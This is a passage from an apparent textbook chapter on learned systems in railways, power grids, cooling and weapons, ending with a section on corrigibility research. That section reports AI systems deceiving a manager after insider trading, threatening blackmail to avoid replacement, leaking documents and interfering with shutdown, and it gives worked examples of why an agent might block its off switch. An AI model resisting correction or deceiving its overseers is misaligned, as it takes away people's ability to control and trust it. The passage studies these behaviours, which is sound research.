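Researchers also test learned dispatching on simulated railways such as Flatland, which Swiss Federal Railways and the contest organiser AIcrowd created. Flatland moves trains on a grid instead of modelling the physics of a real railway, so experiments run faster (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, *Flatland-RL*, 2020). In the contest described in *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021), programs had to bring as many trains as possible to their destinations as quickly as possible, even when some broke down. Leading entries included learned systems that controlled all the trains centrally and others that controlled each train separately.

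Success on the grid has not yet carried over to dense rail traffic. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) reports that existing reinforcement-learning methods for Flatland scale poorly in heavy traffic and try too few departure times. It proposes splitting the decisions among separate parts of the system, but describes real-world reliability as unsolved.

Hong Kong's subway has used automated planning for much longer, to schedule overnight repairs. City University of Hong Kong's *AI Success Stories* dates the first version to 2004 and says it combined written rules with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm searches by trial and error: it generates many candidate schedules, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this. The planner is not a learned system in the way that KI Dispo is, because people wrote the rules for a good schedule.

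In 2014 the planner handled 2,600 jobs a week for 10,000 workers. METRO Magazine's *Hong Kong rail uses artificial intelligence to deploy engineers* (2014) reports that it saved two days of planning a week and gave crews 30 more minutes to work each night, which was worth $800,000 a year. A person approved every decision, according to Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 070914* (2014). Repair planning is a relatively low-risk place to start, because staff can check a schedule before anyone steps onto the track.

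### Rerouting electricity

Grid operators also have to keep the power on each line within its capacity, but they can't directly choose which line the electricity takes. Suppose a city needs 120 megawatts and gets it through two lines that can each carry 100. Because of the lines' electrical properties, one carries 105 and the other 15. If the overloaded line disconnects, the other has to carry all 120 and will probably disconnect too. By changing how the lines are joined at a substation, operators might shift the split to 70 and 50.

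The new split ends the overload, but the city would still lose power if either line failed. A safety program that tests for this would reject both arrangements. Someone would then have to reduce demand or start a generator in the city, and the planner can propose those actions only if its designers included them among its options.

The French grid operator RTE started the "Learning to Run a Power Network" contests to see whether reinforcement learning could make such decisions. A system can't learn by trial and error on a real grid, so contestants used a simulated one. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the task grew from 20 power lines and 5 generators in 2019 to 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020. The 2020 contest tested systems against unplanned outages and, separately, against patterns of supply and demand that were new to them,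 according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021).

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that an entry in a 2019 contest scored zero if the network failed. This rule penalized failure but did not set a hard limit against it. If a contest averaged such scores over 100 scenarios, a system that scored 90 every time would lose to one that scored 100 in 95 scenarios and caused blackouts in the other five.

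A learned policy won the first contest. In 2020, however, four of the top five entries in each part combined learning with a simulator that could predict an action's effects, and the other used only written rules, according to *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024). These results support using learning to narrow a huge number of options and a simulator to check the few that remain. More recently, *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go.

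Companies have been more cautious about using AI in control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool to enter the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. The tool searches for a varied set of good options and gives the human operator evidence for and against each one. This is meant to keep operators from accepting or rejecting its advice without thinking, which is easier to do when a tool offers a single recommendation. The human operator makes the decision, so the tool's use is not evidence that a learned system can safely run a grid alone.

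### Cooling plants

Cooling suits reinforcement learning better than the grid does, because buildings usually warm up slowly enough for people to respond to a mistake. At first, staff at Google's data centres carried out recommendations from the company's AI subsidiary, DeepMind. In 2018 DeepMind described a version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that would use the least energy within the safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checked those settings before applying them. Operators could switch from AI control back to the ordinary written rules at any time. DeepMind reported energy savings of about 30%.

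Savings were smaller when DeepMind and Google tried the approach at two sites with Trane, which makes building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, measured by the developers themselves. They describe difficulties with evaluation, learning from past data and keeping within constraints. Evaluation is hard partly because cool weather lowers energy use under any controller, so a fair test has to compare periods with similar weather and demand.

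A system that saves energy will also tend to operate close to its hard limits. Suppose the limit for a server room is 27 degrees and staff have always kept it at 24. If a warmer room needs less cooling, a learned system will keep it near 27 most of the time. A thermometer that reads two degrees too low would have done no harm at 24, but under the learned system it lets the room reach 29. The hard limit therefore needs a margin for measurement errors, even if it worked for years without one.

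### Guidance on AI in industrial control

*Operational technology* is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical systems such as signals, pumps and power stations. On 3 December 2025, US security agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on using AI in operational technology. The advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), sets out four principles. The first, as CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) summarises it, is to understand the particular risks and effects of adding AI to such equipment. The others concern whether AI suits the task, how to govern and test it, and how to build in oversight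 and safety.

CISA and its partners list model drift and the bypassing of safety procedures among the risks. A model drifts when the process it describes changes and the model no longer matches it. For example, a cooling model trained when the filters were clean will overestimate a fan's effect once the filters clog. Operators can detect this by comparing the model's predictions with later measurements, if the sensors still work. Someone can bypass a safety procedure by connecting the AI's output directly to a machine, or by switching off a check that has blocked too many proposals.

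In the second part of *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, Richta warns that checks on incoming data can reduce errors but usually can't remove them all. She adds that a railway depends more on AI systems as they spread, and may need to keep a fallback that works without AI and staff qualified to use it.

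## Identifying targets and launching missiles

A ship's crew with a missile approaching has no safe way to wait, unlike a railway, which can stop its trains when it doubts its equipment. The crew may die if they hold fire, but they can't undo the mistake if they shoot down an airliner. An *engagement* is the seven-step sequence from noticing an object to destroying it. Machines have performed most of these steps for decades.

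| Step | Question | What older systems do automatically | Where learned systems now enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there? | Radar picks out moving objects | Software finds vehicles in drone and satellite images |
| Classify | What is it? | Written rules compare speed, height and radio replies | Image recognition names the object |
| Choose | Which target, and with which weapon? | Software ranks threats by time to impact | Software lists people or buildings to attack |
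| Authorise | May we fire? | Usually nothing, but some systems have an automatic mode | Few confirmed cases |
| Launch | When does the weapon leave? | The launcher runs through a fixed sequence | Little |
| Steer | Where is the target now? | The missile homes in on heat or radar echoes | Drones follow a target by its appearance |
| Abort | Should we call it off? | Some missiles can self-destruct on command | Little |

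Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once a sailor switches it to automatic. The Aegis system on US warships and the Patriot missile batteries on land have automatic modes too. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground.

All of these systems began with written rules, so autonomous weapons are older than ones that use machine learning. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator chooses the targets and decides whether to attack them.

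### Recognition and target lists since 2022

In Ukraine, learned recognition has mainly taken over the steering of drones. Both sides jam the radio links between pilots and drones, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres before the target. Many newer drones therefore let the pilot mark a target on the screen, then follow it by its appearance. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are rough wartime estimates. A person still chooses the target, but once the link fails, nobody can abort the strike if the drone follows the wrong vehicle.

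Target-listing software is used much earlier in the sequence. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

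If the officers' account is right, the hurry was a choice, because people reviewing a list of names don't have to decide in seconds as a crew facing an approaching missile does. Twelve analysts could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in about three months.

The US military has also used recognition software. A Central Command official told Bloomberg in 2024 that the software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February, and that people had checked its suggestions. A News notes that for most individual attacks, public information doesn't establish how much people were involved.

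### Thirty seconds

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 metres a second. It will hit in 30 seconds. To destroy it at least 5 kilometres from the ship, an interceptor has to meet it by the 25th second. If the interceptor also flies at 1,000 metres a second, it must leave by the 20th. If the radar takes 6 seconds to establish a firm track and the launcher takes 2 to respond to an order, the crew has 12 seconds to classify the object, choose a weapon and authorise the shot.

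The crew also can't wait to see whether the first shot succeeds before firing again. To leave time for a second shot, the first interceptor would have to reach the missile by the 18th second, when the missile is 12 kilometres away. Someone would have to order that launch at the 4th second, before the radar had a firm track. The crew may therefore fire two interceptors at once, so a false alarm would waste two instead of one.

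Detecting the missile at 60 kilometres would raise the crew's 12 seconds to 42. Placing a radar further forward can help human judgement more than making the operators faster. Speed also helps identify the object. An airliner at 200 metres a second takes 150 seconds to cover 30 kilometres, which may be enough time to check a flight schedule or try another radio frequency.

### When most alarms are false

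A classifier that is right 99% of the time can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, and the classifier correctly identifies 99% of hostile tracks and 99% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and it flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless tracks, or 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real.

During a heavy attack, when half of all tracks are hostile, 99% of the same classifier's alarms are correct. A crew that has practised only for heavy attacks will therefore trust the alarms far too much when few tracks are hostile.

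Whether to fire also depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as with the junk-mail filter. Suppose a hit on the ship would kill 200 people and a wrong shot would kill 290 on an airliner. If only lives count, the crew should fire when 200*p* > 290(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the track is hostile. That means *p* > 0.59, so one alarm on a quiet day is far from enough to justify firing.

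A second check that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones. About 91% of the alarms that pass both checks would be real. But a person who looks at the same screen and accepts the classifier's label adds almost nothing, because they repeat its mistakes.

### The Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the Airbus had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the crew's testimony with the recordings of the ship's Aegis system.

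The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported a military code that they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, and then reported that the aircraft was speeding up and descending towards them. The military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had moved on. The airliner did not reply to the ship's radio warnings.

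Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. After hearing "F-14", the crew interpreted later information to fit that identification.

The design made this mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, which appeared elsewhere and only as a number. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, someone had to compare successive readings during the battle. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calculated in his review that the captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is several times longer than in the missile example, but the captain was also directing a gunfight.

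### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, a battery misclassified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew believed that their battery was the target and fired.

The British board of inquiry, whose findings came out in 2004, identified several causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were so broad that an aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was operating without its link to headquarters, where others might have recognised the aircraft, and the crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and focused on recognising general threats rather than false alarms.

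On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that a commander had ordered launchers made ready but had not meant to order a shot. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers allowed it to fire. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot's equipment warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and hit it.

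The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots had engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past as many as 60 batteries, creating millions of chances for the system to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which did not happen in this war, and recommended giving operators more control.

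Human approval is a useful check only if the person has separate information, enough time and a real option to refuse. Even then, the check is less reliable because people tend to trust a machine's recommendation. People misread correct data on the Vincennes, but that does not show that such decisions should be left to machines. The Patriot cases do not show that a person must always approve them either, since a person did approve the shot in the Tornado case.

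### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are moving into military staff work, where they may affect what commanders and leaders consider before anyone detects a target. Researchers have tested them mainly in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an influential early war game in which five models ran invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear attack. The paper's own rerun of the design, with two simple, non-technical changes, produced much less escalation.

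In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

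| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side 14 times, so 7% is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, though it had already chosen very aggressive actions. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

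Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, testing this model only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was with them.

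A larger study found less willingness to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers, depending on the model. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear threats and attacks was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

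The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. The study had no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether experts would agree more often.

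Small changes in wording can matter as much as the facts of the crisis. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 ratings. In half of the prompts, he added a sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and lowered it for all 20 models.

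The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect in 12 models with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support; the weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. Language can also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis in different languages, and according to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

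In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that war games between language models provide data about the models but very little about how people would conduct a nuclear crisis. They also expect models to escalate, because the published literature on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. A model that treats the exercise as a story or a game may choose differently when its advice has consequences.

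The game's objective may explain much of the escalation. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which two nuclear-armed countries run by models avoided war, and avoided it again after one received new tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The designers ran each version a few times, and players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the designers can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

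These objections limit what the games can predict, but they don't make the models look safer as advisers, because real users also set objectives, impose deadlines and phrase questions carelessly. Matlin (2026) reasonably argues in *Position* that war games can expose a model's failures but a good result doesn't establish that the model is safe to use, and that nobody should base plans or policy on such games without a safety case that others can audit.

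### US rules and the new targeting doctrine

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden missile attacks don't need this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases.

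In July 2026, Tan (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026) was still calling for an update to the department's definitions and warned that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The Pentagon revised a separate document, its doctrine for choosing targets, in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that predicts a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current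 practice, so the reply can be consistent with the chapter's prediction.

The Pentagon is also reorganising for such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

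Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who may set limits on a military system. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the company argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. US policy allows autonomous weapons that pass review, so "all lawful uses" could include them.

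In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep Claude out of defence contractors' work. Anthropic challenged both designations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a California court ruled in August that one was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

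MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes both sides of that ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, found that the department could reasonably fear a critical defence system might "fail to engage", because Claude had refused some tasks from government users and Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

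Whether such a model is subordinate depends on whose goals count. If it refuses a lawful order because its maker trained it to, it is obeying the maker and disobeying the user. The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in knowing beforehand what its software will refuse to do. But Anthropic was concerned about the model's ability to tell an airliner from a fighter, and removing the restriction would not improve that ability.

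### What governments agreed in November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

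According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so one country's objection can block a decision. Existing humanitarian law still applies. Whatever weapon they use, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

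Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days before the conference ended. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much weaker because it could allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation.

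VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That sentence does not mention military decisions.

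In an earlier, narrower agreement in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was better documented. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments included this point in their written accounts. Neither agreement included a way to check whether the other side was complying.

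### Banning, regulating or expanding autonomous weapons

The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Most campaigners don't want a ban on all autonomous weapons, which would cover Phalanx. The coalition's best arguments are that a sensor matching a human shape can't reliably distinguish a fighter from someone wounded or trying to surrender, and that once such weapons are cheap, armed groups and criminals will have them too. Opponents reply that a ban would be almost impossible to verify, because a software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one, and that countries that obeyed it could lose to those that didn't. Treaties can discourage a weapon without perfect inspection, but support can weaken when countries feel threatened. In 2025, five European countries decided to leave the treaty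 against anti-personnel mines because of the danger from Russia.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The false-alarm example supports restrictions on when and where a weapon operates, since a classifier that is reliable during a missile attack on a warship at sea can be dangerous near a busy airport. Regulators could limit the area, the duration and the types of target. However, a government can claim to comply with a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" whatever it does. Numerical limits would be clearer, but commanders could change them during a war, and outsiders would seldom find out.

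Supporters of wider use point out that people can't respond fast enough to some attacks, and that jamming makes it impossible to supervise some drones to the end. They also argue that machines could spare civilians because machines don't panic or seek revenge. The Vincennes case gives this some support, since the recorded data was more accurate than the crew's account of it. But a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. If software cut wrong strikes from 10% to 5% but allowed an army to make 300 strikes a week instead of 100, wrong strikes would rise from 10 to 15 a week. The case for wider use is strongest for shooting down missiles, because the enemy decides how many targets there are. It is much weaker for target lists, which the army using the software can lengthen.

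## Testing whether a more capable system accepts correction

In the failures described so far, people were often slow to stop a machine, but the machine did nothing to prevent them. Knight's router would have stopped as soon as somebody disconnected it. A more capable system might find ways to avoid correction, and some researchers argue that almost any goal would give it a reason to. To test whether current systems avoid correction, researchers try to correct a system, or make it seem that someone is about to, and record what it does.

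### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Suppose an agent's objective is the number of parcels it sorts by the end of the day. It expects to sort 1,000 if it runs all day, but there is a 20% chance that staff will switch it off at midday, leaving it with only 500. Its expected total is therefore 900. If it can block the switch in the time it takes to sort 10 parcels, its expected total rises to 990. The plan with the highest score therefore includes blocking the switch, even though the objective doesn't mention survival.

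The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to resist being turned off, acquire resources and protect their goals unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. His example was a chess robot, which would have a reason to resist being turned off because it could then play no more chess. It would also have a reason to acquire more resources and to protect its goal, since a future version with a different goal would play less chess. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he doubted that barriers would help for long, because an intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve.

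An *instrumental goal* is one that a system pursues only because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that many different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones, including self-preservation. For software, keeping the goal unchanged may matter more than survival, because a copy with the same goal could finish the work. Bostrom also listed exceptions, such as that a system might change its own goal so that others could trust it to keep a promise.

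The argument assumes that the system's goal extends into the future, that it can foresee a correction, and that it can act to prevent it. Many decision systems don't meet all of these conditions. A credit model that scores one applicant at a time has no plan that a shutdown would interrupt, and Nasdaq's learned system can only adjust a waiting time. A language-model agent may be able to read an email about its own replacement and act on it, but whether it pursues one goal consistently is less clear. Omohundro predicted that very powerful, self-improving systems would become consistent because inconsistent preferences waste resources, but he was not describing existing systems.

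An agent can also have a reason to resist but lose more by resisting than it would gain. If blocking the switch took as long as sorting more than 100 parcels, the agent would do better to leave the switch alone.

### Why corrigibility is hard to build in

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a system as *corrigible* if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though its goal gives it a reason to resist. It must let them change it or switch it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

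An obvious method is to reward the system for shutting down when somebody presses a button. Suppose the parcel agent expects 1,000 points from a full day's work. If its designers offer 600 points for shutting down on request, it gains by preventing the request, but if they offer 1,400, it gains by provoking one, perhaps by damaging parcels until somebody switches it off. Only a reward of exactly 1,000 removes both incentives, and the right figure changes whenever the day goes better or worse than expected.

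Soares and colleagues examined *utility indifference*, a formula that automatically adjusts an agent's reward. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives the reward it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. It then has no reason to give up any reward to make a press more or less likely, but it also has no reason to give up any to keep the button working. For example, if the agent sorts parcels and writes software for a new conveyor belt, it leaves out a stop control that would take as long to add as sorting one parcel.

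The formula also rewards a kind of self-deception. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. The agent could build a device that presses the agent's button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10 points, so the formula would also give it 10 after tails, doubling its expected score without changing the coin.

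Designers could add penalties for deception or for blocking the button. Soares and colleagues rejected this because the agent would still gain from misleading people, and so would have reason to look for ways to do it that the penalty didn't cover. The help desk's penalty for call-backs had the same weakness. The researchers wanted a system with no incentive to resist, but found no formula that met all their requirements.

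*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off before doing harm. Like the agent with the 1,400-point reward, such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that tries to serve a person but is unsure what the person wants. The machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or *defer*, which means proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the off switch. Because the machine is uncertain, it can learn from the person's choice.

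Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The machine therefore does best by letting the person switch it off, even without a rule requiring it to obey.

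Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is less than 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4, and the machine then prefers to act without asking. The more confident the machine is, the fewer mistakes it takes:

| Machine's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which the machine acts |
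|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0% |

A machine that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring, because the person's decision can't change its estimate. Acting and deferring are both worth 10 if the person never makes mistakes, but deferring is worth less if the person sometimes does. In this example, a machine that leans towards acting defers only if the person is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself.

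Acting without asking is sensible if the machine's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But if the machine is 99% sure of actions that are good only 60% of the time, it acts without asking, and its owner gets an average payoff of 2 instead of the 5.5 they would have got if it had deferred.

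Designers need the machine's uncertainty about what people want to be accurate. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that, when the person is fallible, a machine keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a machine that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

The game covers a single decision, and the machine can learn about the person only from the person's choice. If it could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already objected that a machine can be uncertain about the wrong thing. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It may be unsure which drugs satisfy people most and study the question carefully, but because it has no doubt about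 the goal as its programmers defined it, it may still resist when people try to stop it from drugging them.

### Tests from 2023 and 2025

Language-model agents don't calculate the value of deferring from an explicit formula like this one, so researchers have to observe their behavior. In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a portfolio at an invented trading firm. Its manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. The model then received a tip about an unannounced merger. Although it had been warned that trading on such information was illegal, it made the trade in about three-quarters of runs, and in about nine out of ten of those it gave the manager a false reason. It broke the law less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

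This was an early demonstration that a model could deceive its user without being trained or told to. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody in the experiment tried to switch it off or change its goal.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in situations where they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. In the best-known scenario, an agent with access to a fictional company's email found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The company's new plans also conflicted with the goal in the agent's instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%.

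In another scenario, the agent could leak confidential documents to a competitor. Some models did so because of the conflict between goals, even without a threat of replacement. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model leaked anything. Instructions explicitly forbidding such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran a more direct test of correction in May 2025. OpenAI's o3 model was solving maths problems when it received a warning that a shutdown was coming. It interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not mention allowing one, and in 7 of 100 when they told it to allow one. The 7 runs are the clearer failure, because in the 79 the model may have treated finishing the problems as its most important instruction.

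### System cards and government tests in 2026

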